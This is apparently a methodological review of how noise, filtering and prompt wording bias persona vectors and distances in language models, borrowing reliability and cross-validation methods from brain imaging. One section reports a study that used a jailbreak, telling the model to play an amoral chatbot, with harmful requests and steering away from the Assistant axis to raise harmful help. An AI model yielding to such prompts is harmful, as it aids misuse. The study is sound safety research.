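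Judge filtering reduces noise but can also bias a persona vector. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted trait vectors from 17 saved stages of one model's training. They call the filter crucial for the earliest stages, when the model can barely write and most responses would add only noise. But a filter also changes the mix of responses. If one pirate prompt works nearly every time and another usually fails, the vector will mostly reflect the first. Generating more responses doesn't correct this, because the second prompt will still usually fail.

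### Which variation counts as noise

Whether a source of variation counts as noise depends on what the researcher wants to conclude. A claim that a model represents pirates and smugglers similarly should hold however the pirate prompt is worded, so differences between wordings are noise. If a company wants to know how its product behaves under a particular system prompt, the wording is part of what it measures, and only the questions and responses vary.

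Generalizability theory, a branch of statistics developed around educational testing, makes this choice explicit. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, Kishore (2026) applies it to language models that grade essays and similar texts. The researcher first decides which prompts, models and runs would be equally acceptable, then estimates how much scores vary across each. The acceptable prompts must all measure the same thing, so Kishore treats a paraphrase that adds a grading criterion as a different instrument. By the same reasoning, a prompt that makes the pirate a children's character may define a different persona.

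Kishore's worked example simulates three models grading 120 short texts under four prompts, five times each. Repeated runs with the same model and prompt have a reliability between 0.91 and 0.94, but a single score has a reliability of only 0.74 if other prompts and models are also considered acceptable ways to grade the texts. Averaging five runs raises this to 0.78, while averaging one run under each of the four prompts raises it to 0.84. The size of these effects depends on the simulation's settings, but the example shows how agreement between runs can hide disagreement between prompts.

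It therefore helps to name a reliability figure after what the researcher resampled. *Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026), which simulates people answering personality questionnaires, repeats only the final random draw of each answer. The resulting correlations average between 0.63 and 0.69, close to the test–retest values of short questionnaires in people. The paper still calls its figure "generative stability" rather than test–retest reliability, because people's test–retest scores also reflect real changes between occasions.

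### The variance of a role vector

Take Lu and colleagues' design, with its five system prompts per role and 240 shared questions. For one role, the mean activation of the response to question q under prompt j is

x_jq = μ + a_j + b_q + e_jq

Here μ is the role's vector averaged over all acceptable prompts and questions, a_j is the effect of the prompt's wording, and b_q is the question's effect specific to this role. The residual e_jq covers random variation from sampling and any effect specific to that pairing of prompt and question. The formula omits any shift that a question causes in every role, because comparing roles cancels it.

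The role vector is the average over all 1,200 responses, and if the judge keeps every response its variance is

variance = σ²_prompt / 5 + σ²_question×role / 240 + σ²_residual / 1,200

For a vector, this is the variance summed over all units, which equals the expected squared distance between the estimated role vector and μ. With illustrative variances of 10 for prompts, 24 for questions and 120 for the residual, the total is 2 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 2.2. Prompts account for 91% of it, even though their variance is the smallest of the three.

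This happens because each prompt's effect is the same in all 240 of its responses, so averaging those responses does not shrink it. The design has only five independent prompt wordings. A researcher who treated the 1,200 responses as independent would divide the total variance of 154 by 1,200 and get 0.13, which is about 17 times too small.

The table applies the same formula to other designs.

| Prompt wordings | Questions | Responses | Prompt term | Question term | Residual term | Total |
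|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 240 | 1,200 | 2.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 2.20 |
| 5 | 480 | 2,400 | 2.00 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 2.10 |
| 10 | 120 | 1,200 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.30 |
| 20 | 60 | 1,200 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 40 | 30 | 1,200 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 1.15 |

Doubling the number of responses by adding questions barely reduces the variance. Spreading the original 1,200 responses over 20 wordings cuts it by more than half without extra computation, though someone has to write the prompts. Beyond 20 wordings, the shortage of questions starts to matter more.

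The best design depends on the real variances. If the prompt variance were 0.5 instead of 10, the prompt term would be 0.1 and five wordings would be plenty. Researchers could estimate the prompt variance from Lu and colleagues' rollouts, which pair every prompt with every question. They would average the responses under each prompt and measure how much the five averages differ. In the example, the variance of these averages would be about 10 + 120/240 = 10.5, and subtracting the 0.5 leaves the prompt variance. Five wordings give only a rough estimate. In Kishore's simulation, four wordings gave a variance of 0.053 for one prompt effect, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.016 to 0.996. Kishore recommends six to ten wordings. Averaging the estimate over 275 roles would also make it much steadier.

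The same components show whether a measurement mostly reflects the persona. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) separates variation due to the model from variation specific to a particular pairing of model and questionnaire. When nearly all the variation is specific to the pairing, the result describes that pairing rather than the model. For personas, the corresponding check compares how much roles differ from one another with how much a single role changes between prompts.

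Filtering can make a role vector far noisier than the formula implies. If a role kept only the minimum of ten responses, all from one prompt and ten different questions, the variance would be 10 + 24/10 + 120/10 = 24.4, or 11 times the value for a full set. Because noise inflates distances, the role's distances to all the others would also be too large on average. Publishing the number of responses kept under each prompt would let readers spot these cases.

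### Split-half reliability

Researchers can see how noisy a measurement is more directly than by estimating the three variances in the formula. They divide the data into two halves, make the measurement separately in each, and correlate the results. This correlation is the split-half reliability.

It understates the reliability of the full data, because each half has more noise. Let S be the variance of the signal and N the variance of the noise in the full average. Half the data has twice the noise, so the two halves correlate at r = S/(S + 2N), whereas the reliability of the full average is S/(S + N). A little algebra turns one into the other:

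reliability of the full data = 2r / (1 + r)

This is the Spearman–Brown correction, which *Measuring Psychological States Through Semantic Projection* (2026) applies to a measure quite similar to a persona projection. The study scores people's written answers by projecting text embeddings onto an axis of meaning. It splits each answer into two halves by alternating sentences or words, correlates the halves' scores across participants, and applies the correction if the correlation is positive.

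A split can detect only noise that differs between the two halves of the data. Suppose the true role vectors have a variance of 20 around their common mean, and use the illustrative noise variances from before. If the halves have different questions but the same five prompts, the prompt noise, with a variance of 2, is the same in both and looks like signal. The remaining noise variance in each half is 24/120 + 120/600 = 0.4, so the halves correlate at 22/22.4 = 0.98, which the correction raises to 0.99. A complete rerun with new prompts and questions would correlate with the original at only 20/22.2 = 0.90. For the estimate to generalize over prompt wordings, the researcher must put different wordings in each half.

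With raw role vectors, the common component would make a role's two halves match almost perfectly even if the part specific to that role were pure noise. It also helps to check that a role's two halves match each other better than they match the halves of other roles, as they should, a comparison that Garrido and colleagues found remains valid after centering.

For RSA, the researcher can build a dissimilarity matrix from each half and correlate the two matrices. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) does this with a matrix of relations between 385 personality traits, computed from people's ratings of characters. It split about 3.4 million rating sessions at random 100 times. The matrices from the two halves correlated at 0.998 on average, while the ratings for an individual trait correlated at 0.865. A matrix can be more reliable than the individual trait profiles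 behind it because each entry pools ratings of many characters, which reduces the effect of noise in any one rating. The sessions are not linked to individual people, so one person's ratings can end up in both halves, which may raise the agreement a little.

### Noise ceilings and when they fail

Even a perfect theory cannot correlate perfectly with noisy data. The highest correlation it could reach is called the noise ceiling, which for an averaged measurement equals the square root of the reliability. A reliability of 0.90 gives a ceiling of 0.95. The ceiling matters when researchers judge how well a model's personas match an outside standard, such as the survey answers in Robbani's study of demographic groups, because a modest correlation may be close to the best the data allow.

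*Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026) derives formulas for how the common estimators behave and compares them with simulations and fMRI and electroencephalography (EEG) recordings. It covers models that predict the response of each voxel or electrode, not RSA, but the problems it identifies with split halves also apply to persona vectors.

The signal itself can change between trials. Different people respond to a film in different ways, and even one person may respond differently the second time. The split-half method treats these differences as noise, so the ceiling comes out too low, by an amount that shrinks as the number of trials grows. The same thing happens when five prompts produce five rather different pirates. Whether the low ceiling is a mistake depends on the claim being tested. If a theory is about the average of exactly these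 five pirates, the differences between them are signal, and the true ceiling in the running example is about 0.995. Splitting the data by prompt would give a ceiling near 0.95, which is the right value for a theory about pirates in general.

Errors that the two halves share make the ceiling too high, because the estimator counts them as signal. The ceiling also tends to be too high when the signal is weak and there are few stimuli. Negative reliability estimates have no real square root, so the method sets them to zero, but it keeps estimates that are too high by chance. A study with ten personas that the model barely distinguishes could easily have this problem.

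Maier and colleagues recommend averaging over many different splits and taking the square root only at the end. They advise against split halves when the number of trials is odd, as with five system prompts. Instead, they estimate the noise by dividing the variance across trials by the number of trials, then subtract it from the variance of the average. If the estimated ceiling can only be too low, they report a range. For example, an observed correlation of 0.60 with an estimated ceiling of 0.80 would be reported as 0.60 to 0.75, where the upper end is the correlation divided by the ceiling.

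When both measurements are noisy, the observed agreement falls short for two reasons. The correction for attenuation divides by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

corrected agreement = observed agreement / √(reliability₁ × reliability₂)

The formula also works for cosines. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two independent noise vectors are almost at right angles, so noise lengthens each persona vector but barely changes the dot product of two persona vectors. This makes their cosine smaller. The formula corrects for this using the cosine between two independent runs of the same extraction, which shows how much of the squared length is signal.

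### How many samples make a stable vector

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured how quickly a steering vector stabilises as more data are used to compute it. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Using Llama 2-7B-Chat, Braun computed one for each of 36 datasets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Each question was paired once with the answer that shows the behaviour and once with the other answer, and the vector is the average difference in activations between the two.

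For each dataset, Braun computed a reference vector from 500 pairs of answers, then drew random subsets of 15 to 150 pairs and compared their vectors with the reference. Most datasets reached a cosine similarity above 0.9 with 100 pairs and above 0.95 with 150. The other experiments in the thesis use 250 pairs.

The subsets came from the same 500 pairs as the reference, so the two vectors share some of their noise, which raises the cosine. The effect is easy to estimate. Let each pair's difference be the true direction, with length 1, plus independent noise of variance v. The expected cosine between a subset of n pairs and the full 500 is then approximately

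√[(1 + v/500) / (1 + v/n)]

A cosine of 0.90 at n = 100 implies that v is about 31. Two vectors from separate sets of 100 pairs would then have a cosine of 1/(1 + 0.31) = 0.76. By the same calculation, a cosine of 0.95 at 150 pairs corresponds to 0.86 between separate sets. The lower figures are the appropriate reliabilities because they estimate how closely a second researcher's vector, computed from new questions, would match the first.

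Prompt format mattered much more than the number of pairs. Braun tried seven formats, which varied in whether they included an instruction, five worked examples or the answer. Vectors for the same behaviour from different formats had cosines between 0.07 and 0.86. Vectors from two of the formats without the answer settled fastest, and for most datasets ten pairs were enough to reach 0.95. Yet vectors from the different formats without the answer had cosines of only 0.32 to 0.44 with one another. A vector can be almost free of sampling noise and still depend heavily on the prompt, as the variance formula predicts when the prompt term is large. These formats differ more than paraphrases do, so the prompt variance in a persona study should be smaller than this comparison suggests.

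A vector can steer a model successfully even if its direction is inaccurate. All seven formats produced vectors that worked about equally well on average, and datasets that were easy to steer with one format were usually easy to steer with the others. Moskvoretskii and colleagues similarly found that vectors extracted very early in training could still steer the finished model, although their cosine with the final vectors was only about 0.3. Adding a vector to the activations can change behaviour if part of it points the right way, whereas the cosine between two persona vectors depends on the whole of each vector.

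### The Assistant Axis in 31 languages

Researchers usually extract persona vectors in English and assume that they apply to other languages. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* tests this assumption by building a separate Assistant Axis for each of 31 languages in Qwen 3 32B. It uses 30 roles and 50 questions drawn at random from Lu and colleagues' lists, with the prompts and questions translated by GPT-5.6 Sol, and otherwise largely follows their method.

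The cosine between the English axis and the others ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, with a mean of 0.743. It was higher for languages with more text on the web, averaging 0.846 for languages with over 1% of the pages in Common Crawl, a large web archive, and 0.577 for those with under 0.1%. Across the 30 languages, the rank correlation between web share and similarity to English was 0.774. Chinese was an exception, with a cosine of only 0.62 despite its large share. Qwen's developer is Chinese, and the study suggests that the model's Chinese assistant may have an extra component of rule-following.

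Noisier data could produce the same pattern, since the model plays roles less successfully in languages it knows less well. The judge rated 82% of responses in the best-resourced group as fully in character and only 38% in the least-resourced one. The study therefore repeated the extraction for the two extremes. Two English runs agreed at 0.969 and two Swahili runs at 0.886. The correction for attenuation gives

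0.378 / √(0.969 × 0.886) = 0.378 / 0.927 ≈ 0.41

If English and Swahili had the same true axis, the observed cosine would have been about 0.93. Sampling noise moves the estimate by only 0.03 and explains little of the gap.

It is unclear whether the repeat runs used new roles and questions or only new responses. If they reused the same roles and questions, 0.969 for English and 0.886 for Swahili are too high as estimates of reliability across different roles and questions. For English this hardly matters, because the axis from 30 roles and 50 questions has a cosine of 0.964 with the published axis from the full lists. The study has no such check for Swahili. But for noise to explain the whole gap, the true reliability of the Swahili axis would have to be about 0.15, since √(0.969 × 0.15) is 0.38. Changing the roles and questions seems unlikely to lower it that far from 0.886.

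The study also checked for errors that repeating a run would not reveal. Removing the judge's filter left the correlation with web share at 0.774, so the unequal acceptance rates do not account for the trend. The similarity of a language's vocabulary to English didn't explain it either. Tokenization may explain part of it. Qwen splits text in less common languages into more and shorter pieces, and this was still associated with lower similarity to English after the study controlled for web share. The trend also appeared in Gemma (rank correlation 0.834) and, more weakly, in Llama (0.482).

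Steering tested whether the differences affect behaviour. The study gave the model 315 harmful requests in each of nine languages, along with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around its safety training by telling it to play an amoral chatbot. Without steering, the model gave clear and useful help with 51% of the requests. Pushing the activations towards the Assistant lowered this to as little as 23%, and pushing them away raised it to as much as 58%.

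Steering away from the Assistant along each language's own axis produced harmful help 2.1 percentage points more often than steering along the English axis. Steering toward the Assistant along the own-language axis reduced harmful help slightly more, but the difference was statistically significant at only one steering strength. If the non-English axes were just noisier copies of the English one, they should have steered less well, so this result supports a real difference between languages. The effect is small given how much the directions differ, which fits the other evidence that quite different vectors can steer similarly.

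Translation errors remain the main alternative explanation. No human checked the translations, and a second run with the same Swahili text would repeat every mistake in it. If "provocateur" were translated as a word closer to "criminal", both runs would contain the same wrong character and their results would still agree. The judge could also be consistently too strict or too lenient in Swahili, although the unfiltered results make this less of a concern. The model might also switch to English more often in its default responses than in its role-playing ones, in which case part of the axis would separate English from Swahili instead of two kinds of character.

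To test the translations, researchers could have two or more translators work independently and extract an axis from each version. Translation would become another term in the variance formula, and the agreement between versions would replace 0.886 in the correction. Native speakers could also write the role prompts from scratch, which would show whether the gap persists without translation.

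## Why noise inflates distances and how cross-validation corrects it

Noise makes persona vectors look farther apart than they are, especially for the personas with the least data. Neuroscientists remove this bias by computing each squared distance from independent parts of the data.

### How the bias arises

Write each estimated vector as the true vector plus an error, so that â = a + e_a and b̂ = b + e_b. The squared distance between the two estimates is then

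‖â − b̂‖² = ‖a − b‖² + 2(a − b) · (e_a − e_b) + ‖e_a − e_b‖²

The errors average zero, so the middle term vanishes on average. The last term is a squared length, which is never negative, so it does not vanish. If the errors of the two personas are independent, its average is the sum of their variances:

expected squared distance = true squared distance + V_a + V_b

V_a is the variance of persona a's estimated vector, summed over all units. So two personas that a model represents identically will still appear some distance apart.

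Suppose the true squared distance between two roles is 20 and a single response has a total variance of 400. If each role vector averages 1,200 independent responses, each has a variance of 400/1,200 = 0.33, and the expected distance is about 20.7. If the judge's filter leaves one role with only ten responses, that role's variance is 400/10 = 40, and the expected distance rises to about 60.3. (Responses that share a few system prompts are not independent, so the noise in a real role vector would be larger.)

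If all the vectors are equally noisy, the bias adds the same amount to every distance, so the expected distances keep their order. Unequal noise can change the order. In the table, the smuggler is the role with ten responses.

| Pair | True squared distance | Expected, 1,200 responses each | Expected, smuggler has ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spy and smuggler | 20 | 20.7 | 60.3 |
| Spy and hacker | 40 | 40.7 | 40.7 |
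| Smuggler and hacker | 50 | 50.7 | 90.3 |

The spy's nearest neighbour is the smuggler, but the hacker appears nearer because there are so few smuggler responses. The smuggler also looks far from every other role. The characters that models often refuse or fail to play end up with the fewest usable responses. A researcher could easily conclude that the model represents these characters as unusually distinctive when their vectors are only noisier.

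*Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity* (Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues, 2020) describes the same problem in brain imaging, where researchers often discard trials in which the participant made a mistake. A condition with fewer remaining trials then appears farther from all the others.

Even when the bias is the same for every pair, it distorts the ratios between distances. If it adds 20 to true distances of 10 and 30, they become 30 and 50, so the second pair appears less than twice as far apart as the first, instead of three times. Bias also distorts comparisons between models, because personas will appear farther apart in the model with noisier vectors.

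Two personas that answer the same questions can also share errors, because an odd question may push both vectors in the same direction. Let C be the covariance between their errors, summed over units. The expected distance is the true distance plus V_a + V_b − 2C, so shared errors make two personas look closer than they would with separate questions.

### The cross-validated distance

Divide the data into two halves and compute the difference between the personas in each. If the true difference is δ = a − b, the halves give δ + ε₁ and δ + ε₂, where ε₁ and ε₂ are errors. Instead of squaring one difference, take the dot product of the two:

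(δ + ε₁) · (δ + ε₂) = ‖δ‖² + δ · ε₂ + ε₁ · δ + ε₁ · ε₂

The second and third terms average to zero because the errors do. The last term also averages to zero if the errors in one half are independent of those in the other. The average is then the true squared distance, however noisy the measurements of either persona are. *On the distribution of cross-validated Mahalanobis distances* (Diedrichsen, Provost and Zareamoghaddam, 2016) gives this proof for brain data. The proof assumes that errors are independent between scanning runs but not within a run, so the errors for two personas can be correlated within a half without biasing the estimate.

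A cross-validated distance can be negative. Suppose a model represents two personas identically, and the measured difference in two units is (2, −1) in one half of the data and (−1, 1) in the other. The dot product is −2 − 1 = −3. For an ordinary distance, averaging the halves gives (0.5, 0), and squaring that gives 0.25. Ordinary distances are almost always positive. According to *Estimating dissimilarities*, part of the documentation for the widely available RSA program rsatoolbox, about half of the cross-validated estimates will be negative when the patterns contain no information. Replacing the negative values with zero would raise the average and bring the bias back.

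Zero therefore has a clear meaning for cross-validated distances. If a model ignores the instruction to play a witness and answers as its usual self, the cross-validated distance between the witness and the default Assistant should be close to zero. The ordinary distance would be positive whether or not the model had a witness persona. Neuroscientists test whether a brain region distinguishes two conditions by checking whether the average cross-validated estimate exceeds zero.

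### What the correction costs

Researchers can split the data into more than two partitions. With M partitions, each one gives its own estimate of the difference. The ordinary distance averages all M² products of these estimates, including each estimate's product with itself. Those M self-products cause the bias because they multiply an error by itself. The cross-validated distance leaves them out and averages the remaining M(M − 1) products.

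Using fewer products makes the estimate more variable. Let S be the covariance matrix of the noise in the difference between two full averages. For normally distributed noise,

ordinary variance = 4δᵀSδ + 2 tr(S²)

cross-validated variance = 4δᵀSδ + 2 tr(S²) × M/(M − 1)

The term δᵀSδ measures noise along the true difference, and tr(S²) is the sum of the squared entries of S. Cross-validation increases only the tr(S²) part, which comes from multiplying noise by noise. That part doubles with two partitions but grows by 25% with five and 11% with ten.

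Here are the earlier examples with two partitions, assuming that the noise is spread evenly over 100 dimensions. The true squared distance is 20.

| Responses per role | Ordinary: mean | Ordinary: standard deviation | Cross-validated: mean | Cross-validated: standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 and 1,200 | 20.7 | 0.7 | 20 | 0.7 |
| 1,200 and 10 | 60.3 | 8.0 | 20 | 9.9 |

Cross-validation makes little difference for the well-measured pair. For the other pair, it removes an error of 40 and adds about 2 to the standard deviation. With only ten responses, though, the result of 20 is still a rough estimate, with a standard deviation of 9.9. That standard deviation would fall to 1.4 if the noise were spread evenly over 5,000 dimensions, but a language model's noise is probably concentrated in far fewer directions than the model has units.

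A simulation by Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues shows when cross-validation is worth its drawbacks. They generated pure noise for four conditions, with a correlation of 0.15 between neighbouring conditions, and compared the resulting distances with two theories, one that grouped neighbouring conditions together and one that did not. The first theory fitted better in about 77% of the simulations with ordinary distances, even though the data contained only noise, and in exactly half with cross-validated distances.

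With a real signal added, ordinary distances led to the right theory about 65% of the time. Cross-validated distances did worse with two partitions and better with more than two. If the noise was independent and equal across conditions, ordinary distances always did slightly better in this comparison. Persona data rarely meet that assumption, because filtering leaves roles with very different numbers of responses.

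### Reliability in brain data

An unbiased estimate is of little use if it varies greatly between datasets. *Reliability of dissimilarity measures for multi-voxel pattern analysis* (Walther, Nili and colleagues, 2016) compares three families of measures in simulations and four fMRI datasets: correlation distance; Euclidean distance and its noise-adjusted form, Mahalanobis distance; and the accuracy of a classifier trained to tell two conditions apart. Workshop slides from MRC CBU (2014), a brain research unit in Cambridge, illustrate such a comparison using split-half reliability.

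The continuous distances were substantially more reliable than classification accuracy. Accuracy counts right and wrong answers, so it discards information about how far apart the patterns are. A classifier's boundary also fits less well if all the patterns shift together between scanning runs. Adjusting for the noise in different voxels improved every measure, and the study recommends the cross-validated Mahalanobis distance overall.

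In language models, classification accuracy also reaches its maximum too easily. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, trained classifiers to detect demographic terms from the activations of six language models, using pairs of sentences such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor". The classifiers were almost perfect throughout, even though the separation between the groups ranged from about 8 to 40 standard deviations of the noise. A classifier is already nearly perfect at a separation of 4, so accuracy could not show which groups were farther apart. Personas with strong differences in style would probably produce the same result.

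### How to split persona data

Like split-half reliability, cross-validation misses noise that the two halves share, so system prompts used in both halves still affect the distance.

The size of this error follows from the illustrative variances used earlier for Lu and colleagues' design: 10 for prompts, 24 for questions and 120 for the residual. Each role has five prompts and 240 questions, and the true squared distance is again 20. Matching responses from the two roles always go into the same half.

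| How the researcher splits the data | Expected squared distance |
|---|---|
| No split (ordinary distance) | 24.4 |
| Random split of the responses | 24.2 |
| Different questions, same prompts | 24.0 |
| Different prompts, same questions | 20.2 |
| Different prompts and different questions | 20.0 |

Splitting the responses at random is easiest, but it removes almost none of the inflation. The prompts add 2 to the distance for each role, or 4 in total, and this remains as long as both halves share the same prompts. A distance of 24 is still correct for a study of only these ten prompts.

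Separating both prompts and questions leaves some responses unused in any one split. If one half has two prompts and 120 questions, and the other has the remaining three prompts and 120 questions, only 600 of the 1,200 responses are used. Averaging the results over many random splits makes use of the rest. A researcher can get more partitions by treating each prompt as its own partition, which gives five for Lu and colleagues' roles.

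Filtering can make a proper split impossible. If a role's ten surviving responses all came from one prompt, the researcher can't separate the effect of the role from the effect of that prompt's wording, and has to write more prompts or leave the role out. It also helps to count the surviving responses in each partition first, since a partition with one or two responses will add a great deal of variance.

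Cross-validation does not remove errors that are the same in every split of the data, such as a mistranslated role name or a judge that always rejects sarcastic responses from the pirate persona. The distance estimate still includes these errors as if they were part of the persona.

### The generalized version and shared questions

Caplette and Lippé (2026), in *Improved cross-validated distances for multivariate pattern analysis*, rewrite the cross-validated distance as a difference between ordinary squared distances. With a₁ and a₂ for persona a's vectors in the two halves, and b₁ and b₂ for persona b's, it equals

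½[d²(a₁, b₂) + d²(b₁, a₂)] − ½[d²(a₁, a₂) + d²(b₁, b₂)]

The formula takes the average distance between the personas and subtracts the average distance between each persona and itself. All these distances are between different halves. Caplette and Lippé point out that if the researcher assigns trials to halves at random, the distance between a and b within one half should be just as informative. Their generalized version therefore includes it:

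¼[d²(a₁, b₂) + d²(b₁, a₂) + d²(a₁, b₁) + d²(a₂, b₂)] − ½[d²(a₁, a₂) + d²(b₁, b₂)]

Averaging over more distances reduces the variance. In recordings of the brain's magnetic fields, the generalized distances were slightly more consistent between sessions than the standard ones. They were also closer to the true values in simulations with 306 sensors and 92 conditions.

Persona data break the assumption behind this improvement. Caplette and Lippé warn that the generalized version does not apply when the partitions are fixed instead of random, because noise may then be related across trials. They do not calculate the error this causes for personas that share questions, but a short derivation gives it.

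Let D be the true squared distance, V_a and V_b the error variances within a half, and C the covariance between the two personas' errors when they answer the same questions in that half. The expected distances are:

- between a in one half and b in the other: D + V_a + V_b
- between a and b in the same half: D + V_a + V_b − 2C
- between a in one half and a in the other: 2V_a, and likewise 2V_b for b

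In the standard version, the variances cancel and leave D. In the generalized version, half of the distances between personas contain a −2C term, so the expected result is D − C. Shared questions normally make C positive, which biases the estimate downward.

This bias can be large. A question about grief, for example, will move every persona's activations towards words about grief. Suppose such shared effects have a variance of 240 per question, summed over units. With 240 questions, each half has 120, so C = 240/120 = 2 and the expected estimate of a true distance of 20 is 18. With only 20 questions, as in Wu and Henriksson's trait vectors, each half has ten, so C = 24 and the expected estimate is −4.

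Within-class correction, a related method that averages the distances between individual trials, has the same bias when personas share questions. Caplette and Lippé note that it, too, requires a random design.

The standard version avoids the problem because it subtracts one persona from the other within each half, which cancels any effect a question has on both. But this works only if each question goes into the same half for every persona. If the researcher splits the questions separately for each persona, some questions will land in the first half for a and the second half for b. The effects those questions have on both personas then enter the dot product with a negative sign. In the example with 20 questions, the standard version would also average −4.

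Evidence from a speech model suggests that such shared effects are substantial. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) computed emotion directions from recordings of ten speakers, then recomputed them using a different five speakers for each emotion. Roughly a third of the apparent similarity between two emotions disappeared, which the study attributes to the shared voices. Some of the drop may instead come from noise, because directions computed from five speakers are noisier than those from ten, and noise lowers a cosine. Computing both emotions' directions from the same five speakers would separate these explanations.

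### Why cosines are harder to correct

Independent noise shrinks cosines towards zero, because it lengthens the vectors without changing their dot product on average.

*Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (2026), a study of whether directions inside a language model survive when someone compresses it, calculates the effect for directions computed as the difference between two means. Two estimates of the same direction, made from separate halves of the data, have an expected cosine of about

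1 / (1 + 4/κ), where κ = nρ²/d

Here n is the number of examples in each class, d is the number of dimensions, and ρ is the length of the true difference divided by the standard deviation of the noise in one dimension. With 160 examples per class, 4,000 dimensions and ρ = 10, κ is 4 and the expected cosine is 0.5. The two halves would seem to have little in common, although both estimate the same direction.

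Estimating each squared length from two halves as well, using a₁ · a₂ and b₁ · b₂, still leaves the cosine biased. Each estimate is correct on average, but dividing by an uncertain number introduces bias. When the noise is strong, a₁ · a₂ can be close to zero, which makes the cosine very large, or negative, which can leave no real square root to divide by. The correction for attenuation involves the same division, so it works well for vectors whose halves agree closely but poorly for noisy vectors, where correction is most needed.

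The same difficulty affects correlation distance. An earlier cross-validated version, published by Guggenmos and colleagues in 2018, had to force the denominator to be positive and the result to lie between 0 and 2. Caplette and Lippé found that these limits made the measure look more reliable than it was, because many distances ended up at exactly 2 in both recording sessions and so agreed perfectly. Without the limits, reliability fell sharply.

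Caplette and Lippé instead standardize each pattern so that it has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then apply the cross-validated Euclidean formula. The result, before their generalization, is

½[r(a₁, a₂) + r(b₁, b₂)] − ½[r(a₁, b₂) + r(b₁, a₂)]

where r is a correlation. This asks how much better a persona's halves match each other than they match the other persona. It needs no clipping, and its generalized form was more accurate than the alternatives in their simulations. They acknowledge that it does not remove all the bias.

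Some bias remains when one persona's data are noisier than the other's. Suppose two personas have identical true patterns, but one persona's halves correlate at 0.8 and the other's at only 0.2. The correlation between the personas across halves will be √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4. Subtracting this from the average within-persona correlation of 0.5 gives a distance of 0.1, when the true distance is zero. An uncorrected correlation distance would be 0.6 for the same halves, so the correction removes most of the bias, but a persona with few responses would still look slightly distinctive.

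The cross-validated squared Euclidean distance is therefore the safer choice for ranking personas by distance. A study that needs cosines should also report how well each vector agrees with itself across halves of the data. In *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, the direction for anger had a cosine of 0.65 with itself across different speakers and 0.60 with surprise. It matched surprise almost as well as it matched itself, which a reader could not tell from the 0.60 alone.

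### When the design creates the structure

In *A Bayesian method for reducing bias in neural representational similarity analysis* (2016), Cai, Schuck and colleagues show that unequal and shared errors can produce a pattern of similarities even when the data contain no signal. They analysed a decision-making experiment with 16 conditions that fell into three categories. The similarity matrix for one brain region showed three clear groups, as if the region represented the categories, but they got nearly the same matrix when they ran the analysis on random numbers.

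The groups came from the timing of the task. Each condition could be followed by only certain others, so some pairs usually occurred close together. An fMRI response lasts more than ten seconds, so the responses to neighbouring events overlap. The statistical model that separates them gives the two conditions correlated errors, which look like similarity. In their follow-up, *Representational structure or task structure?* (2019), Cai and colleagues found that the matrix from random numbers explained 84% of the variation between pairs in the real data.

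The problem was worst when the signal was weak compared with the noise. Averaging over participants reduced the random variation but left the false pattern in place. To correct this, Cai and colleagues estimate the similarities directly from the raw recordings with a model that includes the timing and the noise. Comparing patterns from different scanning runs also removes the shared errors, although the resulting correlations are still too low.

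Persona experiments have no such overlap in time, because each response normally comes from a separate conversation. Their errors are correlated because some personas share questions and others do not. Suppose one study extracts five trait vectors from a set of 20 questions, and another extracts five more from a different set of 20. With the variance of 240 used above, each vector has a question error of 240/20 = 12. This error cancels when comparing vectors from the same study, but it adds 24 to every ordinary squared distance between vectors from different studies. The traits would therefore form two clusters, one for each study.

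Cross-validation removes these clusters if both sets of questions are random samples from the same pool. If one set consists of moral dilemmas and the other of requests for advice, the clusters remain, because that difference is present in both halves. Having every persona answer every question fixes this.

A version of Cai and colleagues' test with random numbers could expose false structure created by filtering. For each role in Lu and colleagues' data, a researcher would take the default Assistant's responses to the questions that survived that role's filter and average them as if they were the role's own. These vectors involve no role-playing, so any pattern in their dissimilarity matrix must come from the selection of questions or from noise. If this matrix resembled the one built from the roles' own responses, question selection or noise might explain the structure in both.

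### Current practice in persona research

No persona study appears to have used a cross-validated distance, either standard or generalized. Lu and colleagues compare plain averages using plain cosines, and so do later studies.

*Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) measures the diversity of a set of persona vectors by averaging 1 − |cosine| over all pairs. Independent noise shrinks the cosines, so noisier vectors look more diverse. It also calculates an effective rank, which counts how many directions carry a comparable share of the variance. Noise raises this rank too, because it adds variance in every direction. Neither figure can show that the personas are distinct unless we estimate what noise alone would contribute.

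*Persona Non Grata* (2026) reports cosine matrices for personality traits in four models. In all four, the neuroticism vector has negative cosines with the conscientiousness and extraversion vectors. Independent noise cannot explain this, since it pulls cosines towards zero without changing their sign on average. The exact values are less trustworthy than the signs, and a difference in a cosine's magnitude between two models may only mean that one model's vectors are noisier.

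The same study found that steering with a persona vector usually gave the same attack success rate across random seeds, and took this as confirmation that the vectors encode fixed shifts in behaviour. But rerunning a test with the same vector does not show how much the vector would change if it were computed from new prompts and questions.

Hai and Li's work on demographic terms is the closest use of cross-validation on language models. They estimate the difference between two groups separately in each half of the data, combine the two estimates as in the cross-validated distance, and average over four random splits. On artificial data with 768 dimensions, 300 examples and no true difference, the ordinary estimate of the separation was 3.24 and the cross-validated estimate was 0.50. The remaining 0.50 may arise because separation is a square root, which cannot average zero unless every estimate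 is zero. An error of 3 matters little for the demographic terms, whose separations were all above 8, but it could hide the difference between two similar personas.

Hai and Li also made sure that sentences built from the same context never appeared in both the training and the test data for their classifiers. Persona researchers could do the same with prompts and questions. They would not need to generate new text if they had saved the average activation of each response along with the prompt and question that produced it.

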